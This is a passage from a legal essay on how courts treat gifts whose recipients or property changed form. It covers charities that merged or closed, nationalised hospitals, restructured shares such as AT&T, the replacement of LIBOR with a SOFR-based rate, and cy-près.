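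An older decision, *Re Faraker* (1912), saves gifts on a different ground. A woman who died in 1911 left £200 to "Mrs Bailey's Charity, Rotherhithe". She meant a fund for poor widows of the parish that Hannah Bayly had set up by will in 1756. In 1905 the Charity Commissioners had combined it with thirteen other local charities for the benefit of "poor persons of good character", with no mention of widows. The first judge thought that Bayly's charity had ceased to exist. The Court of Appeal held that an endowed charity cannot cease to exist while its funds remain in charitable use, and it gave the £200 to the combined charity. Lord Justice Kennedy, one of the three judges, agreed, but reluctantly, because the new trustees were "not bound to give one penny to a widow".

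Under *Faraker*, a legacy goes to the body that holds the old charity's funds, while under *Finger* it goes to the body that carries on the old charity's work. The first approach resembles the philosophers' chains, because the judge traces a series of lawful transfers. The second resembles their descriptions, because the judge looks for whatever fits an account of what the charity did. Both usually lead to the same body, but in *Re Bagshaw* (1954) they led to different ones. A woman had left everything to the war memorial cottage hospital at Bakewell in Derbyshire. Before she died, its trustees renamed the charity and widened its purposes to include relief for ex-soldiers. The state then took over the hospital, which carried on in the same building, while the charity kept some of its funds. The court followed the funds, so money she had left to a hospital became available for needy veterans.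 *The Construction of Charitable Gifts* argues that the money should have gone to the committee running the hospital. On the evidence of her will that seems right, because she named a hospital and nothing suggests she knew the trustees could change what their money was for.

The main case on the other side is *Re Ovey* (1885), in which the gift failed because the judge took it to be for a particular hospital in a particular place. Later judges still use *Ovey* to illustrate the purpose of the third step but have been reluctant to follow it. A gift to a "Sheffield Boys Working Home" survived the sale of the home, and one to a "Crippled Children's Home" survived the closure of its premises.

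### Six recipients and one condition

Midworth's 1994 will raised all of these problems, because by the time she died in 2022 the six charities in its substitute clause had between them gone through almost every change a charity can. The clause divided the residue equally among "such of the following that exist at the date of my death".

| Named in 1994 | What had happened by 2022 | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
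| British Camelids Limited | The same company, founded in 1988 | Takes a share |
| British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection | The same company, founded in 1929 and never a charity | Takes a share |
| Brooke Hospital for Animals | Unincorporated; passed everything to a new company in 2002 | The new company takes a share |
| Zoo Check Project of the Born Free Foundation | Born Free, a trust, passed its assets to a new company in 1999, which later dropped the project's name | The new company takes a share for the project's purposes |
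| "Liberty" (Libearty) Campaign of the World Society for the Protection of Animals | The Society, unincorporated, passed its assets to a new company by 2001, which later dropped the campaign's name | The new company takes a share for the campaign's purposes |
| Burstow Wild Life Sanctuary | A trust that closed and left the charity register in 2009 | Its purposes survive; the court will choose who receives the share |

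British Camelids, the charitable arm of the British Llama and Alpaca Association, was administering the estate, and Midworth had been one of its directors. Its barrister, Emilia Carslaw, argued that only the two old companies still existed, so each should take half. This would triple British Camelids' own share from a sixth to a half, or from about £320,000 to about £961,000 if we use the estate's net value of £1,922,343 as a rough stand-in for the residue.

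Carslaw argued that "the following" had to mean the bodies on the list, and that Midworth could not have meant three of the claimants because they did not exist in 1994. Midworth had given an address for every recipient and a charity number for all but one, which suggested that she cared about those bodies and not about causes in general. The condition that a recipient exist at her death applied to both companies and unincorporated charities, and Carslaw said it would be meaningless if the gifts were for purposes. Carslaw also argued that the will did not need fixing, because a solicitor had drafted it and it already provided for recipients that disappeared by giving their shares to the rest.

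She also argued that even if the gifts to the zoo and bear campaigns were for purposes, those purposes were the particular campaigns that donors knew by those names in 1994. The new companies had dropped both names and no longer kept separate funds for either campaign.

Owen Curry, for the three new companies, began with the legal form of their predecessors. He argued that an unincorporated charity exists in law only as a trust for its purposes, so when Midworth wrote that such a charity must "exist", this could only mean that its purpose must exist. A charity number or an address helps an executor find the right body, and he said it would be odd if identifying a charity carefully made a gift more likely to fail. He called *Re Ovey* an exception, which a judge could follow only with some sign that the testator had confined her purpose to one place or one way of working.

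The new companies also had to show that the work continued. According to Withers, the law firm that acted for them, World Animal Protection gave the court a link to the Libearty Bear Sanctuary's webcam. Born Free relied on its current campaigns about zoos, including one it launched more than two years after Midworth's death.

Master McQuail, the judge, accepted most of Curry's case. The Brooke's work for donkeys, horses and mules had always been international, so it did not depend on a London address or a legal form, and its successor was still doing it. The judge took the condition to depend on whether the charity's purposes had ceased to exist. The zoo and bear gifts survived in the same way, though the successors had no separate unit for either campaign. The sanctuary's gift survived too, because other charities in the case also rescued and cared for animals. The judge left two questions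 for a further hearing: what restrictions to place on the zoo and bear money, and which of the parties should receive the sanctuary's share.

### What is left of the condition

Midworth had made survival an express condition, and it is hard to see what effect that condition has after the ruling. Purposes such as rescuing injured wildlife almost never run out, so even the sanctuary, which closed thirteen years before she died and left no successor, met the condition. The ruling also gives "exist" two meanings in one list, since British Camelids had to survive as a company while the Brooke only needed someone to carry on its work. The judge's defence of this reading is partly circular. Master McQuail wrote that any other conclusion would thwart Midworth's intentions "as they are to be construed", but that construction came from the presumption about unincorporated charities.

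There are good replies to the literal reading. The condition still matters for companies, because if British Camelids had dissolved, the other beneficiaries would have divided its share. The literal reading also produces a strange result, since the Brooke would lose about £320,000 because its trustees had moved its work into a company, a change that made no difference to the animals it helps. A testator who wants the strict rule can still have it by writing that no successor may take the gift.

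These replies are strongest for the Brooke, which kept its name, its purposes and its place in the donor's mind, and which no other body could plausibly claim to be. They are weaker for the sanctuary, because people who say that a sanctuary no longer exists usually mean that it has closed, and Midworth had already decided who should benefit if that happened. If the judge had held that the sanctuary alone failed the condition, the other five recipients would each have received about £384,000. Under the ruling, the two old companies are sure of only £320,000 each. If the court gives the sanctuary's share to the three charities with the best claim to its purposes, each of those will receive about £427,000 in total. The purpose reading may therefore keep money from recipients whom Midworth chose as substitutes.

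### British hospitals after 1948

In July 1948 the British government took over the voluntary hospitals, which had relied on donations and patients' payments. Testators had been leaving money to these hospitals for generations, and judges on both sides of the Atlantic had to decide whether a state hospital could receive such gifts.

In the English case of *Re Meyers* (1951), a will left money to several hospitals, some of which were companies. The companies still existed, but the state had taken their hospitals. Mr Justice Harman gave every legacy to the new management bodies, reasoning that nobody gives to a hospital for the sake of "the mere bricks and mortar". On a strict view, he should have paid the companies their legacies. *The Construction of Charitable Gifts* defends the result because the will was concerned with hospitals throughout, which was evidence that the testator had a purpose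 in mind.

New York's highest court decided three such cases in July 1957. *In re the Accounting of Judson* (Conway, 1957) concerned the will of Eliza Ablett, who was born near the London Hospital in Whitechapel and had been a patient there in 1891 and 1892. She died in New York State in 1931, leaving the hospital a fifth of a fund. The money became payable when her stepbrother died in 1951, and the fund was then worth about $800,000. By that time a government minister owned the hospital's buildings and appointed its board. The four local charities that were to receive the other four-fifths also claimed the hospital's share, as did her next of kin.

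The London Hospital had been a chartered corporation since 1758, so a court applying the English test would have started by treating the gift as one to that corporation. Conway did not treat the point as important. He asked what Ablett had pictured, and concluded that it was the buildings, the facilities and "the establishment generally". About 2,200 employees had carried on working, the departments were the same or larger, and the hospital still treated the poor of Whitechapel without charge. In a companion case about a hospital in Dunfermline, *In re the Accounting of Brett* (1957), Conway refused to add a condition that the hospital stay in private hands, since the testator had not written one.

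Judge Van Voorhis dissented in all three cases. He argued that if an American left money to a nationalised hospital, the government could cut its own grant by the same amount and spend the saving in another town. The legacy would then be for Whitechapel "in name only". This is a better objection than any complaint about ownership, because it would hold even if the hospital's staff and beds had not changed. Collins had accepted the principle in *In re the Accounting of United States Trust Co*, the first ruling in the third case, which concerned gifts of $100,000 each to hospitals in Leeds and Bradford. He wrote that if legacies reduced the government's grant dollar for dollar, the money would serve a purpose "entirely different" from the testator's.

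The disagreement was largely about how the British government set hospital budgets. The London Hospital's chief executive testified that the government paid the hospital's running costs minus what it expected to receive from patients, and Conway inferred that gifts were not part of the calculation. At Bradford, legacies had paid for bedside radios and X-ray research equipment. This evidence favoured the majority, but it described current practice, and Van Voorhis was right that nobody had shown the court a law requiring later ministers to continue it.

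No one could say what the donors would have thought of state hospitals. The man who left the money to Leeds and Bradford died in 1907, and Collins declined to speculate about his views. Other testators had anticipated nationalisation. In *Royal College of Surgeons of England v National Provincial Bank* (1952), the House of Lords considered a gift to a hospital for its medical school. The gift was to end if the state nationalised the hospital, which the state later did without taking over the school.

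The hospital cases later helped a New York judge choose between two claimants to a bequest. Lucilla Dunbar had left $50,000 to the endowment of the University of Buffalo, a private university that merged into the State University of New York in September 1962, five months before she died. The State University claimed the money, and so did a private foundation that the old university had set up just before the merger. Regan, the judge, found that the buildings and staff were the same, and that about $30 million of the old endowment had gone to the State University and only about $3 million to the foundation. He chose the State University, on condition that it spend the money at Buffalo. Without that condition, the State University could have spent the money on any of its campuses.

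### When legal form decides

If the Brooke had already been a company in 1994, and had dissolved in 2002 after passing its work to a new one, Midworth's gift would have been to the old company, which no longer existed when she died. About £320,000 would have gone elsewhere, even though the donkeys, the staff and her reasons for giving would have been the same. She probably did not know which of her six charities were companies.

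The Singaporean judge Kwek Mean Luck considered this objection in the case of a man who had left his home to the "National University Hospital Endowment Fund". The fund had changed its name two weeks before he signed the will in 2006. In 2012 its managers moved its S$22 million into a new company and announced that the old fund would dissolve. The man died in 2018. The Straits Times' *Man left $8m house to charity and not relatives* (2023) reports that his son would have received the house if the gift had failed.

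The Singapore High Court gave the house to the new company. First, the underlying trust had never ended, much as in *Re Faraker*, because the board that voted to dissolve the fund was not its trustee and had no power to end it, and the new company had kept the old money apart for the same four programmes. Second, even if the trust had ended, the gift was for the fund's purposes, which the company was carrying on. Kwek added that it is hard to see what a gift to a fund could be for, other than what the fund pays for.

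The old fund was not a company, so Kwek did not have to rule on the English distinction, but he clearly disliked it. He wrote that ordinary testators do not think about incorporation and that the distinction can produce arbitrary results. Australian courts start by treating a gift to a charity as a gift for its purposes, whether or not the charity is a company. A gift to a body that has closed can still fail there, but it survives if a true successor has taken over the work and the testator's intention was wide enough to include that successor. The Ontario Court of Appeal has also been willing to treat a gift to a defunct charitable company as a trust to save the gift.

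Relying on an institution's legal existence can also wrongly preserve a gift after the institution's work has stopped. Cabrini, a hospital company in New York, closed its hospital in 2008 and filed for bankruptcy in 2009. A donor who had left it money died in 2013, about a month before the bankruptcy court issued its final decree. In England a gift to a bankrupt company does not fail, so the money would presumably help to pay its creditors. In New York the donor's representative asked the New York County Surrogate's Court, which had granted a similar request in an earlier case, to rule that the gift had lapsed. New York Appellate Digest (2013) describes a related dispute over gifts to a foundation that still existed but had stopped making grants. The hospital it used to support had closed, and another hospital had taken over the services. The court in that case held that the gifts had been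 meant to benefit a hospital.

The better rule seems to be that a gift to any charity, incorporated or not, is presumed to be for its purposes, and that a company takes the money for itself only where the will suggests it. The English rule has defenders, and it partly fits the nature of a company, which may spend a donor's money on anything within its objects. An executor can also look up whether a company existed on a given day, while proving that its work continued may take witnesses and a hearing. Kwek nevertheless thought the Australian approach more certain. *The Construction of Charitable Gifts* adds that an artificial distinction is tolerable when it prevents a gift from failing, but this justifies only the favourable treatment of unincorporated charities and gives no reason to withhold it from companies.

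Courts would still need evidence about the particular testator. Kwek noted that judges should lean towards saving charitable gifts but must not strain a will to do it, because the relatives or other recipients lose whatever the charity gains. Four of the five judges in Gurney's case thought that saving her gift to a closed Catholic school would have gone beyond what she wanted.

### What people think survives

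The purpose reading would be easier to defend if testators thought of an institution as lasting as long as its purpose does. Rose, Schaffer and Tobia (2018), in *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*, tested how ordinary people judge whether a thing has survived a change. They ran four online studies, recruiting 250 people for each and excluding those who failed comprehension questions, which left between 168 and 203 per study.

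One study described the Iserlohn Institute, a school in Nazi Germany that taught mainly academic subjects and a little Nazi ideology. Each participant read that a new rector had either kept only the academic courses, kept only the Nazi courses, turned the institute into an organisation helping Jews, or turned it into a chemical weapons laboratory. The researchers counted the first two changes as preserving the institute's purpose, which was teaching, and the last two as destroying it. The first and third were changes for the better, and the others for the worse. Participants then rated whether the old institute still existed, from 1 (it had gone) to 7 (it had survived). The other studies used the same design for a band, a scientific paper and a gardening tool.

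| Average rating that the old thing still exists (1–7) | Purpose preserved | Purpose destroyed | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 3.79 | 2.62 | 4.11 | 2.39 |
| Band | 4.05 | 2.94 | 3.20 | 3.69 |
| Scientific paper | 3.64 | 2.20 | 3.62 | 2.37 |
| Gardening tool | 4.68 | 3.45 | 3.95 | 4.09 |

Preserving the purpose raised the rating by 1.1 to 1.4 points in every case. Whether the change was for the better had a larger effect for the institute, a slightly smaller one for the paper and no reliable effect for the band or the tool. The researchers also asked how well each change fitted the thing's "true purpose". In causal models of the answers, only this judgement of purpose directly affected whether people thought the thing had survived, and any effect of the change being good or bad came through that judgement.

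This supports the courts in one respect, since people do connect an institution's survival with its purpose. But even when its purpose was preserved, the institute averaged 3.79, on the "gone" side of the midpoint, and only the gardening tool was clearly above the midpoint. The design may partly explain this, because half of the people in the "purpose preserved" group had read that the institute now taught nothing but Nazi ideology, and many of them may not have agreed that its purpose was intact. Rose and colleagues acknowledge two other worries, that "true purpose" may sound like praise and that the changes of purpose may simply have been bigger changes, but they argue that their data are evidence against both.

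A more serious difficulty in applying the results to wills is that these studies kept the organisation and changed its work, whereas in Midworth's case the work continued and the organisation was replaced. An earlier experiment by Rose is closer to Midworth's case. He described a rock that supplied minerals to micro-organisms and was then either dented or ground to powder. People's answers depended on whether it still fed the micro-organisms, and he found no effect of the type of damage.

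Zeng and Rips, in *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, showed 58 students objects that broke in two, such as a tube that its owner used for pole jumping, and asked how likely each piece was to be the original. Pieces that could still serve the same purpose scored higher, by up to about a point on a five-point scale. A second experiment with 32 students gave the same pattern. People might therefore favour the half of a divided charity that kept up its old work, but findings about broken objects may not apply to charities, which have trustees, donors and bank accounts.

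Participants in these experiments were not asked where anyone's money should go. A donor could believe that the Brooke of 1994 no longer exists and still want its successor to have her legacy. Another could agree that the London Hospital is the same hospital but object to paying for it once the state does. To test the courts' presumption directly, researchers would have to describe a charity's closure or merger to people who had left it money, and ask them who should receive the money now.

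## Property and benchmarks that changed form

In the charity cases, the recipient had closed or changed, but the property can also disappear or take another form. If a man leaves his piano to his niece in his will and then sells it, she usually gets nothing. Lawyers call this *ademption*, the failure of a gift of a specific thing because the estate no longer contains it at death. Ademption doesn't affect a gift of £5,000, because an executor can raise the money from anything in the estate. According to *Destruction, Disposition, or Change in Character*, a chapter on Colorado law, a slight change of form doesn't cause ademption as long as people can still identify the thing.

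Shares change form more often than objects such as pianos, because a company can merge, divide or reissue its stock without any action by its shareholders. Judges have used two rival tests when property left in a will has changed form. Under the *identity* test, a judge asks whether the thing the testator described is still in the estate. Under the *intention* test, the judge asks whether the testator would have wanted the recipient to have whatever replaced it.

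### The Lambeth waterworks

*Re Slater* (1907) is the leading English case on whether property that has changed form is still the property given in a will. A man left the income from his money in the Lambeth Water Works Company. Before he died, a public body called the Metropolitan Water Board acquired the company under an Act of Parliament, and he received Board stock in exchange. Sir Herbert Cozens-Hardy said that a judge must look for the thing given, and may trace it only into something "changed in name and form only, but which is substantially the same thing", a test later quoted by Linn, a Pennsylvania judge. The court treated the exchange as a sale of the company to the Board, so the gift failed.

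*Estate of Tillmann* (California Superior Court, 1909) says the Board succeeded to the company's rights, duties and property, so Lambeth households presumably got the same water through the same pipes. Similar continuity later saved the legacies to Britain's nationalised hospitals. It didn't help in *Slater*, where the waterworks was the gift rather than the recipient. The testator had given away an investment in a private company, and a claim on a public board is a different investment.

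Parliament had forced the exchange on him, but that made no difference. In *In re the Accounting of Brann*, a New York decision that follows *Slater*, Cardozo (1916) writes that English courts once made ademption depend on intention, so a change that a public authority imposed did not count. By 1907 they had abandoned that test and looked only at whether the property had changed.

It is hard to know how much property can change before a gift of it fails. Linn's case concerned a man who left "my Ohio Fuel Corporation stock" when he owned 209 shares. The company combined with another, and after several exchanges and stock dividends the recipient's executors claimed 33 preferred and 228 common shares in the new company, plus an interest in 45 shares of an oil business it had spun off. Linn held that the gift had adeemed, partly because the testator had agreed in writing to the transfer of the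 old company's assets. He thought this change quite unlike a state bank's conversion into a national bank. A Kentucky court, however, had let a gift of bank stock survive when the bank consolidated with another. The Delaware Court of Chancery (1938) found the facts of the Kentucky case similar in principle to those of *Slater*, and noted that the courts in those two cases had reached opposite conclusions.

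An executor can often apply the identity test from share registers, and nobody can defeat it by inventing a conversation with the testator. But under this test, a gift can fail because of paperwork that the testator never connected with her will. Genevieve Wheeler of Washington moved a retirement account into another kind of retirement account without changing her will. The probate court held that this extinguished her gift of the money, but the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the decision.

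### When the company makes the change

The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute that American states can adopt, handles shares differently. Its section 2-605 appears in Maine law, and the Maine Legislature's *Increase in securities; accessions* states that a gift of securities the testator owns when she signs the will includes certain securities she later acquires because she owned the first ones. FindLaw's *Increase in securities; accessions* lists the other qualifying kinds, including shares in another organisation that she receives through a merger, a reorganisation or "other distribution". Cash she receives before death is not part of the gift.

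Under these rules, the person left the Lambeth investment would probably have received the Board stock, because an acquiring organisation gave it to the testator in exchange for what he already owned. The gift would still have failed if the Board had paid him the same value in cash, so the form of the replacement continues to matter.

Section 2-606 covers specific gifts more generally. The North Carolina General Assembly, comparing the code with the state's case law, quotes the section's first exception to ademption, which lets the recipient claim any part of the purchase price that a buyer still owes at the testator's death. Later clauses cover replacement land or goods that the testator bought, and allow a payment equal to the lost property's value if the evidence shows that the testator did not intend the gift to fail.

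The cause of a change was irrelevant in *Slater* but is often decisive under section 2-605. A company's reorganisation doesn't suggest that a shareholder has changed her mind about her will, though her selling the shares and spending the money might. The section therefore follows what most testators probably want, and an executor can still apply it from records. For ordinary shares, the section seems better than either of the older tests alone.

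### Ten shares of AT&T

The US government sued to break up AT&T's monopoly on American telephone service. Under the settlement, AT&T grouped its 22 local companies into seven regional ones and gave them to its shareholders. *The Divestiture of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a report for the US Congress, calls this the largest restructuring in corporate history. On 1 January 1984, someone with ten AT&T shares kept them and became entitled to one share in each of the seven regional companies.

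Many people had already left "AT&T stock" in their wills. An executor could still hand over the stock, but it now represented a much smaller business. The New York judge Bernard Bloom had to decide who should take the regional shares of a woman who died in 1985. In 1982 she had left a total of 1,625 AT&T shares to 17 people. She owned 2,262 AT&T shares both then and at her death, when they were worth $47,366 and the regional shares she had received on them were worth $115,697.

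Louis Parise, one of five people who shared the residue, argued that the will's gift of AT&T shares "owned by me at the time of my death" did not include shares in other companies. On his reading, the 17 recipients of that gift would divide about $34,000 of stock. With their proportion of the regional companies' shares, they would divide about $117,000.

Bloom ruled for the 17 people who had been left AT&T shares. Those shares had traded above $57 when the testator signed her will but between $17 and $18 at the break-up, which suggested that the local companies had made up much of the value of her gift. She had received the regional shares only because she owned AT&T stock, and the tax authorities did not treat them as income. The residue was large without them, and Bloom did not believe the testator meant to add $115,697 of stock to it for five people when she had chosen 17 others to receive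 most of her AT&T holding.

The obstacle was Cardozo's decision about an earlier corporate break-up. Alice Leavitt's will left 30 shares of Standard Oil in trust for her brother and then for charities, and the rest of her estate to a friend. In 1911 the US Supreme Court forced the company to dispose of its subsidiaries, and Leavitt received shares in 39 of them. Her original shares were worth $12,600 when she died, and the subsidiary shares were later worth about $20,000. Cardozo applied *Slater* and gave the subsidiary shares to the friend. He reasoned that the original 30 shares were intact and that the new ones were like an unusually large dividend.

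Bloom argued that Cardozo had really decided the case on Leavitt's intentions. Leavitt had amended her will nine months after the break-up, when she already held the new shares, and added $1,700 of small legacies. If the new shares had gone with the old ones, nothing would have been left to pay those legacies. The woman in Bloom's case had also amended her will after a break-up, but only to replace a beneficiary who had died. That difference is a good reason for treating the two women differently. Bloom's other distinction, that Standard Oil shares had not lost as much value, is weaker, because in both cases the new shares came to be worth more than the old.

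A Florida court went further in favour of the named recipient. William Bahret left "all of my shares" in AT&T to his late wife's daughter. After the break-up, he used an option AT&T offered its shareholders to sell his shares in six of the regional companies and put the money into the seventh, BellSouth. He died with 452 AT&T shares and 681 BellSouth shares. Scheb (1986), in *McPhee v. Estate of Bahret*, gave her both holdings under a statute similar to section 2-605. Scheb conceded that the statute did not deal specifically with such an elaborate break-up, but held that Bahret's investment had changed only in form. That is a generous reading, since Bahret had chosen to sell. In an older Pennsylvania case, a testator had exchanged bank stock for a bond, openly intending the bond for the people who were to receive the stock, and they got nothing.

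The AT&T split was in one respect easier to handle than the gift for Czechoslovakia. Money spent in one successor state could not be spent in the other, but a person can own shares in eight companies at once. The judges could therefore give the recipient all the shares, which together were worth roughly what the testator had owned before, and never had to decide which company counted as AT&T.

### Why LIBOR contracts could not be amended

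The end of the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, left a far larger number of documents with a term that no longer worked. LIBOR was an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow without security. Each working day, a panel of banks estimated borrowing costs, and an administrator discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. Lenders charged customers that rate plus a fixed margin. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023) puts the contracts that used LIBOR at more than $200 trillion.

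After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks largely stopped borrowing in this way, and investigators found that some of the panel banks had manipulated their answers. For several years "LIBOR" still referred to a published rate, although the market it was meant to measure had almost disappeared. The dollar panel ended on 30 June 2023, and a temporary substitute calculated from other market rates was published until September 2024.

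Most parties to LIBOR contracts were still alive or in business, so in principle they could agree on a new rate. *Standard Chartered Plc v Guaranty Nominees Limited and Ors* (Flaux and Foxton, 2024) describes one attempt. In 2006 the bank Standard Chartered issued $750 million of preference shares, which paid a dividend at a set rate and had no end date. From 2017 the rate was three-month LIBOR plus 1.51 per cent. The bank proposed a replacement in 2022, but it needed 75 per cent of the votes cast and got 67 per cent. Such votes are hard to win because the owners are scattered, many never vote, and any rate that saves the payer money costs the recipient the same amount. American law also generally forbids changing a bondholder's right to interest without that holder's consent.

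Many contracts had a *fallback*, a rule fixed in advance for what happens if a term fails. Standard Chartered had three. If no rate appeared on the screen, it was to ask four banks in London for quotations, then, if that failed, three in New York, and finally use whatever LIBOR rate was in effect. The drafters had planned for a temporary outage. Once LIBOR had ended permanently, no bank would quote and no rate was in effect.

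### A new rate and a fixed spread

In March 2022, Congress passed a law for LIBOR contracts governed by American law. The resulting chapter of the U.S. Code, *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)*, requires the Federal Reserve Board to choose a replacement rate. On the first London banking day after 30 June 2023, the Board's rate automatically replaced LIBOR in every contract that had no workable fallback. Clauses that required someone to poll banks or reuse an old LIBOR figure became void. The Board's rate also applied if a contract let someone choose a new rate and that person didn't do so in time. Congress left alone any contract that named a usable replacement, and it let parties opt out in writing. Nobody could sue over the use of the Board's rate.

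The replacement had to be based on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities. A lender holding that collateral takes almost no risk, so SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR. Most lenders and investors would have lost money if Congress had simply swapped one rate for the other, so it added a fixed *spread* to SOFR.

The method came from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body that consulted the market in 2018 and 2019. The *IBOR Fallback Rate Adjustments Rule Book* sets out the two steps. First, the overnight rate is compounded over a period matching the LIBOR term, here three months. Then the spread is the median difference between the two rates over five years. If L is three-month LIBOR on a given day and R is the compounded SOFR rate that corresponds to it, then:

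spread = median of (L − R) over the five years before 5 March 2021 = 0.26161 percentage points

The median is the middle value when the differences are put in order, so a few days of panic hardly move it. If five daily differences were 0.10, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35 and 1.40 points, the median would be 0.26 and the average 0.46. SOFR was first published in April 2018, so the figures for the earlier part of the five years relied on estimates by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

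The period ended on the day the British regulator announced when each version of LIBOR would be discontinued. ISDA, the trade body, confirmed that the announcement fixed the spread, and Paul, Weiss' *LIBOR Cessation* records that the data company Bloomberg published the figures the same day. Congress later wrote them into the statute.

Standard Chartered's shares were outside the American statute because English law governed them. The bank asked the English High Court to approve the same rate, but some investment funds that held the securities argued that it should buy the shares back instead. The judges, Flaux and Foxton, approved the rate. They held that LIBOR was "a means to an end, not Holy Writ", a way of keeping dividends in line with the cost of borrowing, so the parties must have intended the bank to use a reasonable alternative if LIBOR ended. They called this "a form of contractual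 cy-près". The lawyer Leonard Hoffmann had made the same comparison in 1981, when he advised that loans tied to a discontinued Bank of England rate should move to the nearest equivalent.

One preference share, with $100,000 paid up, shows what the change does to a payment. Suppose three-month SOFR is 4.30 per cent. The dividend rate is 4.30 + 0.26161 + 1.51 = 6.07161 per cent a year, so the dividend for exactly a quarter of a year is $1,517.90. The spread accounts for $65.40 of it. Whether the holder gains or loses depends on what the gap between LIBOR and SOFR would have been in that quarter:

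| Gap that LIBOR would have had over SOFR | Dividend under LIBOR | Dividend under the new rate | Effect on the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 points (calm markets) | $1,477.50 | $1,517.90 | Gains $40.40 |
| 0.26161 points | $1,517.90 | $1,517.90 | None |
| 1.00 point (a crisis) | $1,702.50 | $1,517.90 | Loses $184.60 |

The experts on both sides agreed that a fixed spread would be too small in a crisis and too large in calm markets, but they disagreed about the overall effect. The bank's expert calculated that the new rate would have exceeded LIBOR about 84 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2023. The funds' expert used Treasury rates in place of SOFR and found that LIBOR would have been higher 68 per cent of the time between 1986 and 2019. Flaux and Foxton preferred the first comparison but did not think the case depended on it. Both experts accepted that no available rate was closer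 to LIBOR, and the original fallbacks showed that the parties would tolerate an approximate figure. The judges also allowed for a different rate if a better one appears later.

### A price list that stopped

A court can set a price when a contract's own method for setting it stops working. In *Oglebay Norton Co. v. Armco, Inc.*, decided by the Ohio Supreme Court in 1990, a 1957 contract required Oglebay's ships to carry iron ore for the steelmaker Armco. The price was to follow the rate that a trade journal, *Skillings Mining Review*, published for a leading shipper. If that failed, the companies were to consider what leading independent ship operators charged. After 1985 the journal published no new rate, and the operators' charges were no longer public either. Armco argued that the contract had therefore ended, but the courts upheld it and set a price.

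The Ohio judges disagreed because the evidence showed that the companies had meant to stay bound even if both pricing methods failed. They had joint ventures and shared directors, Armco owned Oglebay stock, and Oglebay had committed its fleet to carrying Armco's ore. The trial court had set $6.25 a ton as a reasonable price for the 1986 season. Armco had paid $5.00 the year before, another shipping company had quoted it $5.90, and Oglebay's expert had proposed $7.44. The Supreme Court upheld $6.25 as an acceptable price within that range.

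The judge did not derive $6.25 from a calculation, and another judge could have chosen $5.90 on the same evidence. For later years, the trial court ordered the companies to negotiate a rate every season until 2010, with a mediator if they could not agree. That remedy requires parties who can negotiate, which a dead testator cannot do.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) cites this case as an example of an index that vanished, and offers evidence that a missing term can often be predicted from the rest of the contract. Arbel and Hoffman hid terms in real contracts and asked people and AI language models to predict them. Lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and the models 88 per cent, but the models were right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman suggest trying the method on wills. It should work best for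 a testator with conventional wishes. The parties in their study had also thought about the hidden terms and written them down, whereas Oglebay and Armco had apparently never considered what to do if both pricing methods failed.

### Why a hospital is harder to convert

Converting LIBOR was possible because LIBOR and SOFR are both percentages, and analysts had five years of figures for each. They could calculate the difference, or spread, between the two and add it to SOFR. SOFR still did not measure bank borrowing, and the British regulator accepted that even its temporary version of LIBOR, built from SOFR and the same spread, no longer represented the original market. But investors had bought a stream of payments, and the new rate could produce payments close to those they expected.

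An old hospital and its successor have no such common unit. Suppose the successor to Mill Street Hospital treats twice as many children but charges half of them. A delegate can count the patients and the fees but cannot calculate how much of the testator's wish has been lost, because she never said how many extra patients would make up for one child who had to pay. With a cause, such as ending slavery, it is difficult even to count, because its supporters may want quite different things next.

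The date mattered because the market had settled on the five-year median in 2019, before anyone knew what the figure would be, so neither borrowers nor lenders could pick the period that suited them. A cause may have no closing date at all. Hospitals sometimes close on a known day, but the method for choosing a successor is usually settled later, when every claimant knows what it stands to gain. British Camelids, for example, argued for its reading of Midworth's will when that reading would have tripled its share.

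Congress could also impose one answer on every American contract that needed it. The AT&T break-up had a fixed ratio, a date and a court-approved plan, but families still went to court because the plan settled what shareholders would receive but not who should inherit it. Section 2-605 now closes most of that gap. Public authorities have some power of this kind over charities, but after the Charity Commissioners merged Hannah Bayly's fund, judges still had to decide who should receive a later gift to it. Nobody has the authority to declare a cause over and name its replacement.

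## Purposes whose object has disappeared

A judge can use cy-près (from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible") to redirect an individual charitable fund whose purpose has failed. Gifts to hospitals that have closed often survive without cy-près because the work continues. Cy-près matters more when no work remains, for example because the slaves have been freed or the disease has died out.

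### How a court redirects a fund

In American courts, anyone asking for cy-près traditionally had to show that the donor's purpose had failed and that the donor had a general charitable intention. If they showed both, the court chose a new purpose close to the original. If the donor had wanted only the named purpose, the money went back to the donor's estate, and usually on to the heirs. According to *Beyond Donor Intent*, an article on cy-près, trust documents rarely deal directly with whether the donor's intention was general, so heirs can often dispute it.

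A leading American decision, *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (Gray, 1867), describes an English case in which a testator left money to continue *The Voice of Humanity*, an animal-protection society's quarterly magazine. When he made his will, no issue had appeared for nearly a year. The judge held that the testator had wanted to support the magazine, not its principles, so the gift failed. The judge added that if the magazine had still been running when the will was made and had closed later, a court could have carried out the testator's general intention.

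Under Gray's version of the rule, if circumstances change after a workable charitable gift has taken effect, the money does not go back to the heirs unless the donor limited the gift to one institution or method.

In England, the *Charities Act 2011* sets out when a purpose has failed and how to choose a new one. Under section 62, a court can act if the original purpose has been fulfilled as far as it can be, if it cannot be carried out, or if it uses only part of the money. A purpose can also fail in law while it is still possible to carry out, if others now provide for it adequately or if it is no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use the money. To judge suitability, the court weighs the spirit of the gift against present social and economic circumstances.

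The Act does not define a general charitable intention. Section 62 leaves in place the other conditions the courts had set for cy-près. Section 63A treats some gifts as made to charity in general because nobody could discover their donors' intentions, as with coins in a collecting box.

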